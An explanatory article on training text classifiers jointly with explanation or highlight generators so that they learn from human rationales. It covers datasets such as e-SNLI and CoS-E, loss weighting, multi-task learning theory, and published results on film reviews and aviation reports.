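# Training a text classifier jointly with an explanation generator to learn from human rationales

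## What does it mean to train a classifier on human explanations?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "spam" to an email or "negative" to a film review. Developers usually train one on texts that people have labelled by hand. Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* that a yes-or-no label carries only one bit of information, even though the annotator has read and understood the text. Learning from explanations aims to capture more of what the annotator understood. The annotator also records the reason for the label, and the training procedure uses both.

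Researchers call such a reason a rationale. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of rationales and identifies two main forms, plus a smaller group with a fixed structure, such as a chain of facts. A highlight consists of the words, phrases or sentences in the input that support the label. A free-text explanation is ordinary prose that may include words and facts not found in the input.

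The dataset e-SNLI has both forms for the same texts. Its task is natural language inference, in which the classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, give this example, with the highlighted words in bold:

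| | Text | Form in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | A 2-3 year old **blond** child is kneeling on a couch. | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Hypothesis | The child has **brown** hair. | 0 0 0 1 0 |
| Label | Contradiction | one of three classes |
| Free-text explanation | The child would not have brown hair if he/she was blond. | the words themselves, in order |

The input has 16 words, not counting punctuation, so the highlight is a sequence of 16 digits, two of which are 1. In Hartmann and Sonntag's notation, the input is (x₁, …, x_L) and the highlight is (a₁, …, a_L). The free-text explanation is a word sequence (e₁, …, e_M) of any length M, which is 11 here. The highlight marks "blond" and "brown", but only the free-text explanation records that blond hair rules out brown hair.

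*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human rationales to an existing corpus of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers saw each pair with its label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and then wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of those words. They had to highlight words in both sentences for a contradiction and at least one word of the premise for an entailment, while for a neutral pair they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. The researchers graded 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.6%, and about twice that for entailment, where workers often gave only part of the reason. The rule about reusing words makes the written explanations resemble the highlights, which makes the dataset less useful for comparing the two.

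CoS-E is a smaller dataset with both forms. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected it for *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, using multiple-choice questions that require common sense. One question is about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The right answer is "have fun", and the annotator's explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. The first version covers 8,560 questions, each with a highlight and a short explanation from a single annotator.

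### Highlights on film reviews

The idea of collecting highlights to train a classifier goes back to *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007). The team took 2,000 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half positive and half negative, and one member highlighted 1,800 of them, marking between eight and nine phrases per review on average. Annotators were told to mark the phrases that would best persuade someone to see or avoid the film, but they did not have to find every one.

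Their classifier was a support vector machine, which in this case gave every word in the vocabulary a weight and added up the weights of the words present in a review. A total above zero meant "positive". For each highlighted phrase the researchers made a copy of the review with that phrase masked out (in practice they deleted it), and they required the classifier to be less sure of the copy than of the original. Write **x** for the original review, **v** for the copy, **w** for the weights and y for the correct label (+1 or −1). Ordinary training asks that y(**w**·**x**) be at least 1. The new constraint asks in addition that

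y(**w**·**x** − **w**·**v**) ≥ μ,

where μ is a margin that the researchers tuned. The two texts differ only in the words that went missing, so the constraint amounts to a demand that those words carry weight in the right direction. If a positive review scores just as high without "the romance was enchanting", training has to raise the weight of words like "enchanting". Some violations are allowed, at a cost, since annotators make mistakes. With 1,600 training reviews the constraint raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, on test reviews that had no highlights at all.

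One concern about collecting rationales is the extra annotation time. Zaidan and colleagues timed four annotators, two of them authors and two paid students, on sets of 50 reviews. The annotators labelled the first set, highlighted the second with the labels already known, and did both on the third. For three of the four, labelling and highlighting together took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as labelling alone. The fourth, who was the fastest at labelling alone, took 4.5 times as long. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, later summarised this as a doubling, which is fair as a typical figure. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) found a similar ratio with 178 crowd workers and single sentences about films, which took 141 seconds to label and 263 seconds to label and highlight.

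The 2007 results allow only a rough check of whether highlighting is worth the extra time. If highlighting doubles the work, labeling and highlighting 800 reviews takes about as long as labeling 1,600. The 800 highlighted reviews gave 89.3% accuracy and the 1,600 label-only reviews gave 88.5%, a difference of fewer than two reviews in a test set of 200. Highlighting only half of the 800 reviews seems a better use of time, since it gave 89.2% accuracy for roughly three quarters of the work.

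Annotators also need to agree on what to highlight, or the classifier will learn one person's habits. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) measures this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It reports 0.71 for the film reviews, 0.74 for e-SNLI and 0.62 for CoS-E. This agreement is substantial, but any single highlight could still be quite noisy.

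Zaidan and colleagues wanted to train classifiers with fewer labels. Later researchers also sought better accuracy on data that differ from the training set. Classifiers often rely on shortcuts. Camburu and colleagues cite a classifier that separated texts on Christianity from texts on atheism with 94% accuracy, partly by using words in the message headers such as "Posting" and "Host". Highlights should steer training away from such cues, and Joshi and colleagues found some support for this. In one of their settings, highlights left accuracy at about 94% on the dataset that supplied the training examples, but raised it from 92.1% to 94.8% on Yelp reviews. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, had less consistent results with four models and six datasets. Highlights helped one of the models when the topic changed, but the effect varied with the task and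 the model.

The third aim is to build a model that gives users a reason along with each label. A method can achieve this without making the labels more accurate.

### Encoders, heads and losses

The 2007 classifier used only which words a review contained. Most later work starts from a pretrained neural network called an encoder, which splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and its context. The best-known encoder, *BERT* (2018), is trained without human labels. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that a word in the middle of a text is hidden during training, and the network learns to predict it from the words on both sides.

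Developers turn an encoder into a classifier by adding a head, a small extra layer that converts vectors into an answer. A head for whole texts takes one vector, usually that of a special marker at the start of the input, and outputs a probability for each label. A head for single words takes every token's vector and outputs a decision for each token. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing to train it on the labelled examples. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), fine-tuning trains the head from scratch and adjusts all of the encoder's parameters (110 million in the smaller version of BERT) to suit the task.

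The standard measure of error in fine-tuning is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the correct label is "contradiction" and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss. The same measure works for a highlight, where each token is either highlighted or not, and for a free-text explanation, where the model predicts each next word from its whole vocabulary.

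Networks of this size are still used alongside large language models because they are fast and cheap. According to Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a specialised model typically makes a decision in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a large language model takes half a second to five seconds and can cost 40 to 400 times as much. The gap depends on the hardware and the length of the text.

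### Four ways to use an explanation

Hartmann and Sonntag sort the methods into four groups, which differ in how they use explanations during training and in whether the trained classifier needs an explanation for every new text.

**Regularisation** is the usual choice for highlights. The training procedure scores how much each input word mattered to the classifier's decision, and adds a penalty to the label loss where those scores differ from the human 0s and 1s. In the example above, the penalty would grow if "couch" scored high and "blond" scored low. Once trained, the classifier needs only the text. Free-text explanations can also be used if they are first converted to 0s and 1s. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) puts a 1 on every input word that also occurs in the explanation, apart from stopwords such as "the". In the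 blond child example, that rule would mark five words instead of two: "blond", "brown", "hair" and "child" twice. It would also discard the "would not … if" that makes the sentence an explanation.

**Turning explanations into noisy labels** is the most common approach for free text. Hancock and colleagues worked on tasks such as deciding whether two people in a news sentence are married. An annotator might explain a "yes" by noting that the phrase "her husband" appears within three words of the second name. A parser converts the explanation into a small program that checks other sentences for the same pattern. A filter discards programs that mislabel the example they came from or give every sentence the same label. The remaining programs vote on the labels for a large pool of unlabelled sentences, with more reliable programs getting more weight. An ordinary classifier then trains on the resulting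 labels and needs no explanations at test time.

On the marriage task, 30 explanations gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 50.1. Ordinary training reached 41.8 with 3,000 labels and 55.0 with 10,000. Training on explanations therefore required far less labelling, but this depends on the pool of about 22,000 unlabelled sentences and on reasons simple enough to turn into a program. The hamburger explanation would probably be hard to turn into one.

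**Explain-then-predict** works in two stages. The first produces a rationale from the input, and the second predicts the label from that rationale. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the original design for highlights, by Lei and colleagues in 2016, in which one network selects words and a second classifies the text from those words alone. This design was meant to guarantee that the selected words were responsible for the label, and its selector learned without human highlights. Where human rationales exist, the first stage is trained on them. The first stage must produce a rationale for every new text before the second can label it.

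Rajani and colleagues used a looser version on CoS-E, in which the second stage received the question as well as the generated explanation. Accuracy on the development questions rose from 63.8% to 72.6%. It was 65.5% when human explanations were available only in training, and 89.8% when they were also available at test time. The 89.8% overstates how well the method works, because the annotators knew the right answer when they wrote their explanations, and 58% of the explanations contain it.

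**Joint training**, a form of multi-task learning, treats the rationale as a second thing to predict. One model learns to label the text while another learns to produce the human explanation, and the two share most of their parameters. Usually they share an encoder, with one head for labels and one for explanations. For a highlight, the explanation head makes a yes-or-no decision on each of the example's 16 tokens. For free text, it is a language generator that writes the 11-word sentence. The explanation affects the label only through the shared parameters, so at test time the classifier needs no rationale, and a developer who wants only labels can leave out the explanation head.

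Zaidan and Eisner tried something similar in 2008, before pretrained encoders existed. They trained a classifier together with a model of how annotators choose their highlights. They tied the highlight model to the classifier's weights and discarded it after training. On the film reviews, this approach made better use of the highlights than the masking method had.

There is little direct evidence on which of the four works best. Hartmann and Sonntag found almost no studies that compared them, and in the one that compared joint training with regularisation, regularisation did slightly better.

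## How can predicting explanations improve a classifier that never reads them?

Joint training minimises the sum of two losses. The label loss measures how badly the model labels a text, and the explanation loss measures how far its rationale departs from the human one:

L = L_label + λ · L_explanation

The loss weight is λ (lambda), and setting it to 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) uses the same objective for any number of tasks, with a weight for each. A text with a label but no rationale has no explanation term, so annotators don't need to explain every example.

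The model has three groups of parameters: those of the shared encoder, the label head and the explanation head. To lower the loss, each training step uses its gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. Changing the label head does nothing to the rationale, so the explanation loss has no gradient there. The explanation head gets no gradient from the label loss for the same reason. Only the encoder gets both:

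change in encoder parameters = −η · (∇L_label + λ · ∇L_explanation)

Here ∇ stands for the gradient and η (eta) for the step size. The classifier can gain from rationales only through the second term in the brackets. That term affects the label head indirectly, in later steps, by changing the vectors the encoder passes to it. Joint training therefore helps only if the changes to the encoder that make rationales easier to predict also make labels easier to predict.

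### Why a second task can help

The standard argument that predicting extra outputs can improve a model's main task comes from *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997), which reports experiments on small neural networks with one hidden layer and several outputs. One network learned to steer from simulated images of a road while also predicting eight other things, such as the positions of the centre line and the edges of the road. Its steering error was 15.9% lower than that of the best network trained on steering alone, although both received the same images.

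Another experiment is closer to learning from rationales. The network had to locate the doorknob in pictures from a robot's camera and tell single doors from double ones. People also clicked on features such as the door frame and the edges of the door in the training pictures, and the network had to predict these positions too. The clicks were needed only for training. Predicting the extra positions reduced the network's error by 23.5% on doorknobs and 31.4% on door types.

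Caruana attributes such gains to the summing of gradients at the shared layer, which can help in several ways. Suppose two tasks both depend on some feature of the input, such as whether a review contains strong praise. If the noise in their training data is independent, a network that uses the feature for both tasks can average some of it out, which has an effect like adding more examples. The network can also learn more easily which inputs the feature depends on, which is hard to learn from a few noisy labels. Highlights should be especially useful here, since they record which inputs mattered to a person.

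Some features are also easier to learn from one task than from the other. A label on a 700-word review carries little information about any one word, while a highlight marks each word with a 0 or a 1. Once the explanation task has taught the encoder a useful feature, the label head can use it too, which Caruana calls eavesdropping. Finally, several networks may fit the labels about equally well, and training on two tasks tends to settle on one that suits both.

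The steering experiment shows how an extra prediction task can direct a network to small but important parts of the input. Networks trained only to steer often ignored lane markings, which take up little of the image and are sometimes missing. A network that must also predict where the markings are has to represent them, and its steering output can then use that representation. Predicting explanations could similarly help a classifier represent a short but decisive phrase in a long review.

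Extra outputs might also help for reasons unrelated to their content, such as adding noise to training or changing the effective learning rate. Caruana tested this by shuffling the extra targets among the training examples, so that each image was paired with the road or door positions from another image. The benefit disappeared on all the problems tested, which is good evidence that it came from the content of the targets. Shuffling rationales among examples would be a useful control too.

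The gain from training on extra tasks can be large when data are scarce. In ranking pneumonia patients by risk, with 100 to 800 training patients, a single-task method needed about 50% more data to match the multi-task version. But extra tasks do not always help. Adding one output to a pneumonia network improved its predictions for low-risk patients and seemed to make them slightly worse for higher-risk patients. Caruana advised testing the method on each new problem.

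More recent theory supports part of this argument. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, analyse a simplified linear network that learns a main task and an auxiliary one together. Let feature d have the coefficient m_d in the main task and a_d in the auxiliary task. Among all the solutions that fit both sets of training data, the one with the smallest weights also minimises

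2 · Σ_d √(a_d² + m_d²)

Statisticians call this penalty the group lasso. It penalises a feature less in one task if the other task already uses it. If the explanation task gives a feature a coefficient of 1, giving it 0.5 in the label task as well adds only 0.24 to the penalty. The same 0.5 on a feature that the explanation task does not use adds 1. Training that favours small weights will therefore tend to base the label decision on features that also predict the rationale, adding others where they are needed to predict the labels.

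Joint training works best when the two tasks need exactly the same features. Lippl and Lindsey found that when tasks used similar but not identical features, joint training of nonlinear networks beat single-task training only if the main task had few examples. On real images, joint training helped a convolutional network but not a vision transformer, whose architecture is closer to BERT's. So there are good reasons to expect some benefit from rationales, but the theory doesn't guarantee one for a large text encoder.

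### An example with two words

A very small model shows how the explanation loss can change a classifier, sometimes for the worse. Its encoder stores one number for each word, starting at 0. The label head adds up the numbers for the words in a review and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. The explanation head takes one word at a time and predicts "highlighted" if that word's number is above zero. Both heads have a fixed weight of 1, the loss weight is 1, and training takes a single step of size 1.

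Both heads use the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for a yes-or-no question. It turns a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. At the start every score is 0, so every predicted probability is off by 0.5. Each loss therefore moves a word's number by 0.5, up if the right answer is yes and down if it is no.

The table shows the numbers that the label head receives after one step, for two separate reviews. The annotator highlighted "gripping" in one and "dreadful" in the other.

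| Training signal | Positive review: (gripping, film) | Negative review: (dreadful, film) |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| Label and highlight | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Label and highlight, with the highlight score multiplied by the class | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Label and highlight, with a separate number for each head | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) |

The label alone doesn't show which word made the first review positive, so the classifier gives "gripping" and "film" equal credit. The highlight adds 0.5 to "gripping" and subtracts 0.5 from "film", which leaves all the credit with "gripping". The classifier has then learned from one example what would otherwise take several.

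The same procedure goes wrong on the negative review because a highlight marks a word as important without recording which class the word supports. The label pushes "dreadful" down by 0.5, but the highlight pushes it back up to 0. "Film" goes down twice, once because the review is negative and once because nobody highlighted it. The classifier therefore treats "film" as the sign of a negative review.

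Multiplying the highlight score by the class, +1 for positive and −1 for negative, solves the problem. A highlighted word in a negative review should then have a number below zero, and the result is (−1, 0), as wanted. Real highlights are ambiguous in the same way. Zaidan and colleagues had two people annotate the same film reviews, and found four phrases that one person highlighted as evidence for a positive label while the other highlighted at least part of them as evidence for a negative one. One of these phrases began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

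The last row of the table shows a different failure. In this row, each word has two numbers, one for the label head and one for the explanation head, and the highlight changes only the second. The explanation head learns to predict highlights, but the classifier's predictions are the same as they would have been without them.

This could happen in a real encoder, which has hundreds of numbers for each token. Wu and colleagues prove a version of the result for linear regression. If the shared part of the model has at least as many dimensions as there are tasks, an optimal solution exists in which every task gets the parameters it would have had on its own, so two dimensions are enough for two tasks. They conclude that developers have to limit the size of the shared part if they want information to pass between tasks.

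In Caruana's experiments, however, joint networks did better than single-task ones even when the joint network was larger than all the single-task networks combined, and more tasks usually required a larger shared layer. These results are compatible with the proof, which shows only that a solution without transfer exists. Training may well reach a different solution, and the group lasso penalty is one reason it might. For a pretrained text encoder, the amount of sharing should be measured in each case.

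### A model of the annotator

Zaidan and Eisner avoided both failures by design. Their classifier is a log-linear model, which works like the label head in the two-word example but has a vocabulary of 17,744 words. The highlight model trained alongside it describes how an annotator who knows the classifier's word weights would go about highlighting a review. They chose the parameters of both models together to maximise

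∏ᵢ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) · p_φ(rᵢ | xᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

multiplied by a term that keeps the parameters small. In this formula xᵢ is a review, yᵢ its label and rᵢ its highlight. The classifier's word weights are θ (theta), and φ (phi) describes the annotator's habits. The first factor is the probability of the label, and the second is the probability of the highlight given the review, the label and the word weights. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a label loss plus an explanation loss.

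The two factors share the word weights θ. Some settings of θ fit the labels well but make the annotator's highlights very improbable. Training moves away from those settings, even if this slightly worsens the fit to the training labels.

The highlight model is a conditional random field, a standard tool for labelling sequences. It assigns a probability to a whole sequence of 0s and 1s, so the decision on one word can depend on the decision on its neighbour.

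One is the word's importance to the classifier. The highlight model looks up the word's weight in θ and multiplies it by the class, the same correction used for "dreadful film". The model learns how strongly this product affects highlighting, with separate strengths for words that support the label and words that oppose it. The learned strengths, 14.68 and 15.30, were almost equal, so the log-odds that the annotator highlights a word rise by about 15 times its class-adjusted weight. This is the highlight score from the two-word example, with a head weight of 15 instead of 1. The word "succeeds" had a weight of 0.13 in the classifier, so its odds of being part of a highlight in a positive review were about seven times those of a word with a weight of zero.

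The other kind of evidence is the shape of a typical highlight. People mark phrases, so highlighted words are often next to each other, and highlights tend to end at punctuation or at the end of a grammatical phrase. If an annotator marks "the romance was enchanting", the words "the" and "was" are included with the rest. A model without this information about phrases could explain why those two words were marked only by raising their weights in the classifier, which would be a mistake.

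Accounting for most words *not* being highlighted is just as important. In the two-word example, a second training step on "gripping film" would push the weight of "film" from 0 to −0.23, because only a negative weight can confidently predict that a word is not highlighted. The conditional random field can treat "not highlighted" as the default, so a neutral word can keep a weight near zero.

### A head that absorbs the signal

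Zaidan and Eisner deliberately made their highlight model worse at predicting highlights so that the highlights would influence the classifier's weights. Models of this type usually have a separate parameter for each word, which would let this one learn directly that annotators tend to highlight "great". The researchers allowed such parameters only for five function words, such as "not" and "very", that often begin a highlight. The highlight model could therefore learn about "great" only through the word's weight in the classifier. If annotators kept highlighting "great" in positive reviews, the only way to account for it was to raise that weight.

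The two-word example shows what can go wrong without this rule. Suppose the explanation head has its own number for each word, which is added to the shared one. These numbers have reached 3 for "gripping" and −3 for "film", while the shared numbers are still at 0. The head now gives the correct highlight digit for each word a probability of 95%. Its remaining error is only 0.05 per word, so one joint training step changes the shared numbers to (0.55, 0.45). The label alone would have changed them to (0.5, 0.5), so the classifier has learned almost nothing from the explanation task, even though the head has nearly solved it.

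The same thing can happen in a neural network. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, analyze how much one training step changes the vectors that an encoder produces. To a first approximation, the change is a product of three terms. One depends on how the encoder relates examples to each other, and another on the direction in which the head's output is sensitive to changes in the vectors. The third, which they call the energy, is the gap between the correct answer and the head's current prediction. As that gap closes, the head passes smaller gradients back to the encoder.

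Ren and colleagues studied how long to train a new head in ordinary fine-tuning before letting the encoder change. In one of their experiments, on photographs, training the head for a while but stopping before it fully converged gave the best results. They did not test rationales, but the formula applies to any head trained with cross-entropy. It suggests that an explanation head that learns quickly on its own will do little to improve the classifier. Neural tagging heads and text decoders carry this risk because both have many parameters of their own.

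A low explanation loss is not a reliable sign that the classifier has benefited. In one of Zaidan and Eisner's experiments, the full highlight model had 115 features, but almost all of the improvement in labelling came from six of them: two that depend on the classifier's weights and four that record whether neighbouring words are highlighted. The other 109 made the model significantly better at predicting highlights but hardly affected the labels.

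### Why the loss weight had to be so small

Zaidan and Eisner first gave the two losses equal weight, and the classifier got noticeably worse because there were far more highlight decisions than labels. A set of 100 reviews has 100 labels but about 74,000 words, each marked 0 or 1, so training could reduce the total loss much further by improving the highlights than by improving the labels. They then tuned the weight on the highlight loss using separate data, typically settling between 1/300 and 1/50.

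These values make sense because, by a rough calculation, they put the two losses on a similar scale. For one annotator, the explanation loss on held-out reviews was about 0.073 per word, or around 5,400 for 74,000 words. Multiplying that by the loss weight gives between 18 and 108. A classifier that guesses at random has a label loss of about 69 on 100 reviews, assuming both losses use natural logarithms.

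In the two-word example, one step on "gripping film" with a loss weight of 3 gives (2, −1), so the classifier treats "film" as a sign of a *negative* review. With a weight of 0.1, the result is (0.55, 0.45), and the highlight has almost no effect. A weight that is too large or too small could therefore make useful rationales seem unhelpful.

No single loss weight is right for every task. In one of Caruana's pneumonia experiments, the error was lowest when each extra task counted about as much as the main one. But each of those extra tasks had one target per patient, whereas a highlight has hundreds per review. Averaging the highlight loss over the words of each review would have the same effect here as summing it and using a loss weight of about 1/740. Two experiments can therefore report very different loss weights even when rationales have much the same influence in both.

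Caruana found that joint training usually worked best when all the tasks reached their best performance at about the same time. If the main task peaks early, it cannot benefit from what the network later learns from the others. If the extra tasks begin to overfit, they can cause the main task to overfit too, because the tasks share a representation. Caruana dealt with this by lowering the learning rate for the tasks that learned fastest. Zaidan and Eisner instead trained the classifier and the highlight model alternately. They first fitted the classifier to the labels alone, then fitted the highlight model to the classifier, then adjusted the classifier with the highlight model held fixed. They repeated the last two steps until nothing changed.

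### What the highlights added

Zaidan and Eisner tested the method on the film reviews from 2007, with highlights from the original annotator, A0, and three new ones. Each had labelled and highlighted the same 100 reviews. The table compares the method's accuracy on 200 test reviews with that of the earlier masking method, which used a support vector machine (SVM).

| Annotator | Log-linear, labels only | Log-linear, joint training | SVM, labels only | SVM, masking |
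|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 71.0% | 76.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| A3 | 73.0% | 76.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% |
| A4 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| A5 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 72.0% |

Joint training raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on average, and masking raised it by 2. Most of the improvements over training on labels alone were statistically significant. Joint training's lead over masking is less certain. For A0, it is one percentage point, or two reviews out of 200. With only 20 training reviews, joint training gained between 1.4 and 3.2 points over its own baseline and was never more than one point ahead of masking.

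Larger training sets were available only for A0. From 200 to 1,600 reviews, joint training was significantly better at every size than the same classifier without highlights. It was also better than the masking SVM at every size, but the difference was not significant at 200, 1,000 or 1,600 reviews. The two methods start from different classifiers, and the SVM was slightly better before either method used highlights, so this comparison slightly favors the SVM.

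The researchers also tested whether modeling each annotator separately helps. They trained the classifier on one person's highlights while using a model of another person's highlighting habits. Accuracy was usually highest when the highlights and habits came from the same person. For annotator A0's highlights, it was 76.0% with A0's own habits and 73.0% or 74.0% with another person's. Ten of the twelve mismatched pairs still beat training on labels alone, and the other two equalled it. Many of these differences amount to only a few test reviews.

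### Joint training or regularisation?

Zaidan and Eisner describe the second part of their objective as a "rationale-based regularizer" that could improve any classifier. This description fits because their explanation loss, like regularisation, penalises importance scores that match the human highlight poorly. In a linear classifier, a word's importance score is its weight multiplied by the class, which gives its contribution to the correct label. But the method is also joint training, since its two models share parameters and learn together. Hartmann and Sonntag write the loss for regularisation as a label loss plus an explanation loss too, so the formula alone does not distinguish the two approaches.

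In practice, these methods differ in how much the explanation model can learn independently of the classifier. Standard regularisation has no separate explanation model, so the penalty can be reduced only by changing the classifier. Zaidan and Eisner added 115 parameters for the annotator's habits and made sure that almost none of them could substitute for knowledge about particular words. An explanation head on a neural encoder usually has no such restriction. It can learn more complicated relations between text and highlight, but it can also reduce its loss in ways that don't improve label prediction.

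*Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, 2020) presents a neural version of the 2008 model. BERT replaces the word weights, and a conditional random field again predicts the highlight from the text and the label. The field uses separate weights for positive and negative reviews. Unlike the one in the 2008 model, it takes BERT's vectors directly as input, so it can learn which words people tend to highlight.

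The team wanted to improve the highlights more than the labels. They trained on 25,000 labelled film reviews and 1,200 highlighted ones. Sharing BERT between the two tasks raised the F1 score for highlights from 42.6 to 45.4, before the highlight model used the label at all. Label accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.3%. On a second task, detecting propaganda in news articles, highlights improved again, but the F1 score for labels fell from 65.8 to 64.1. The less restricted head may be part of why the labels gained so little. But the film classifier was also already very accurate, and fewer than one in twenty of its reviews had a highlight, so the experiment cannot show how much each factor mattered.

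## How does joint training work with highlighted words, and what has it gained?

Most neural versions of joint training leave out the conditional random field and classify each token separately as part of the rationale or not. The simplest example is the basic model in *Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization* (Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee, 2021).

Take the example of the blond child. BERT produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token, **h**₁ to **h**ₙ, and another vector, **h**₀, for the marker at the start of the input. The label head reads **h**₀, and the explanation head, called a tagging head when it marks tokens, reads each token's vector:

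p(y | x) = softmax(W**h**₀ + b)

p(rⱼ | x) = softmax(V**h**ⱼ + c)

Here y is the label, rⱼ is the highlight digit for token j, and softmax rescales scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The heads have no parameters except W, b, V and c. Every token gets the same V and c, so the tagging head can tell "blond" from "couch" only if the encoder gives them different vectors. The loss for one text is

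L = −log p(y | x) − (λ/n) · Σⱼ log p(rⱼ | x)

Suppose the tagging head gives "blond" a 20% chance of belonging to the highlight and "couch" a 10% chance. "Blond" then adds 1.6 to the sum and "couch" only 0.1, so the training step mainly changes how the encoder represents "blond". The label head doesn't use the vector for "blond", but both heads depend on the same lower layers. Each layer of BERT computes its vector for the marker from the previous layer's vectors for all the tokens, so a change in the lower layers that makes "blond" easier to tag also changes **h**₀.

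The tagging head has 1,538 parameters, while the encoder has 110 million. The head can only take weighted sums of the encoder's outputs, so once its weights are as good as they can be, the highlights improve only if the encoder does. The classifier may still not improve, because the encoder may store what it learns about highlights in parts of its output that the label head doesn't use.

A text without a highlight has no second loss term, so it trains only the encoder and the label head. Developers have to distinguish a missing highlight from one made up entirely of 0s, which would teach the tagging head that nothing in the text supports the label. When highlights are rare, the explanation task also updates the encoder less often. If one text in twenty has a highlight, about two-thirds of random batches of eight texts contain none.

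### Film reviews and aviation reports

The largest gains come from *Combining Unsupervised Pre-training and Annotator Rationales to Improve Low-shot Text Classification* (Melamud, Bornea and Barker, 2019), which studied classifiers trained on at most 400 labelled texts. It used the highlighted film reviews from 2007 and reports on aviation safety incidents. The classifier had to decide whether each incident was caused by a lack of proficiency or by the physical environment. Annotators had highlighted about 62 of the 737 words in an average review, but about 7 of the 262 words in an average aviation report.

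BERT's running time grows with the square of the length of the text, so the team ran it on each sentence separately and combined the results into one vector for the whole text:

**t** = Σᵢ wᵢ · **h**₀(sᵢ)

Here **h**₀(sᵢ) is the marker's vector for sentence i, and wᵢ is the weight of that sentence. In plain joint training the weights are equal. The label head takes **t** as input, while the tagging head takes the token vectors of every sentence. The explanation loss is the cross-entropy averaged over the tokens in the text. Because of this averaging, a long highlight doesn't outweigh the single label's loss, and the researchers could add the two losses with a loss weight of 1. They also tried attaching the tagging head to a lower layer of BERT, which didn't help.

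Their second version weights each sentence by the average predicted probability that its tokens belong to a highlight. In one review, a sentence calling the film *Snatch* a "terrific sophomore effort" got a weight of 0.1299, while a sentence describing the plot, about young toughs trying to break into boxing, got 0.0001.

The label loss could train these weights too, but Melamud and colleagues found it better to block that gradient, so that only human highlights train the tagging head. Otherwise the head might raise the probabilities in any sentence that helped fit the training labels, even if a person would not have highlighted that sentence. The label loss still trains the encoder through the sentence vectors.

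The table gives test-set accuracy for this second version and for the same BERT model trained on labels alone, with equal sentence weights. Each figure is an average over 30 random samples of training texts.

| Training texts | Film reviews, labels only | Film reviews, with highlights | Aviation reports, labels only | Aviation reports, with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58.5% | 58.4% | 60.2% | 58.8% |
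| 60 | 70.7% | 81.6% | 65.6% | 69.5% |
| 200 | 83.8% | 90.9% | 72.2% | 78.3% |
| 400 (aviation: 380) | 86.2% | 92.2% | 72.8% | 81.0% |

With ten texts or fewer, both models' accuracy was close to chance. With 20, highlights made no difference to accuracy on film reviews and slightly lowered it on aviation reports. The benefit on film reviews peaked at 10.9 percentage points with 60 texts, then shrank to 6.0. On aviation reports it kept growing, from 3.9 points to 8.2. The researchers had chosen all their settings using film reviews, so the aviation result is good evidence that the method works on a different kind of text.

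These gains are large enough to justify the extra annotation time. If highlighting doubles the work, 200 highlighted reviews take about as long to annotate as 400 labelled ones, but they gave 90.9% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for the labelled ones. For the aviation reports, 200 highlighted texts gave 78.3%, compared with 72.8% for 380 labelled ones. Both leads are much bigger than the 0.8 points in the 2007 experiment. Sometimes there are no more texts to label, and then highlights may be the only way to get more information from the annotators.

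Highlights in only 20 texts can still improve a classifier, even though joint training failed at that size. Melamud and colleagues built a simpler classifier that averages pretrained word vectors, giving more weight to words that resemble the highlighted ones. It then compares the result with the average positive and the average negative review. With 20 film reviews, this classifier reached 75.9%, against 62.5% without highlights and 58.4% for the jointly trained BERT. The jointly trained BERT overtook it at 60 reviews on the film data, but only at 200 on the aviation data. So fine-tuning a large network seems to be what limits accuracy when there are very few texts.

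It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from sharing an encoder. The tested model uses its predicted highlights to weight sentences, so it still needs its tagging head at test time. Results for plain joint training appear only in a figure for the development set, the reviews the team used to choose its settings. On those reviews, both versions clearly beat the models trained on labels alone, by up to 10 points, and the version with sentence weights gave steadier results. Sharing the encoder therefore probably helped, but there are no test-set figures for how much.

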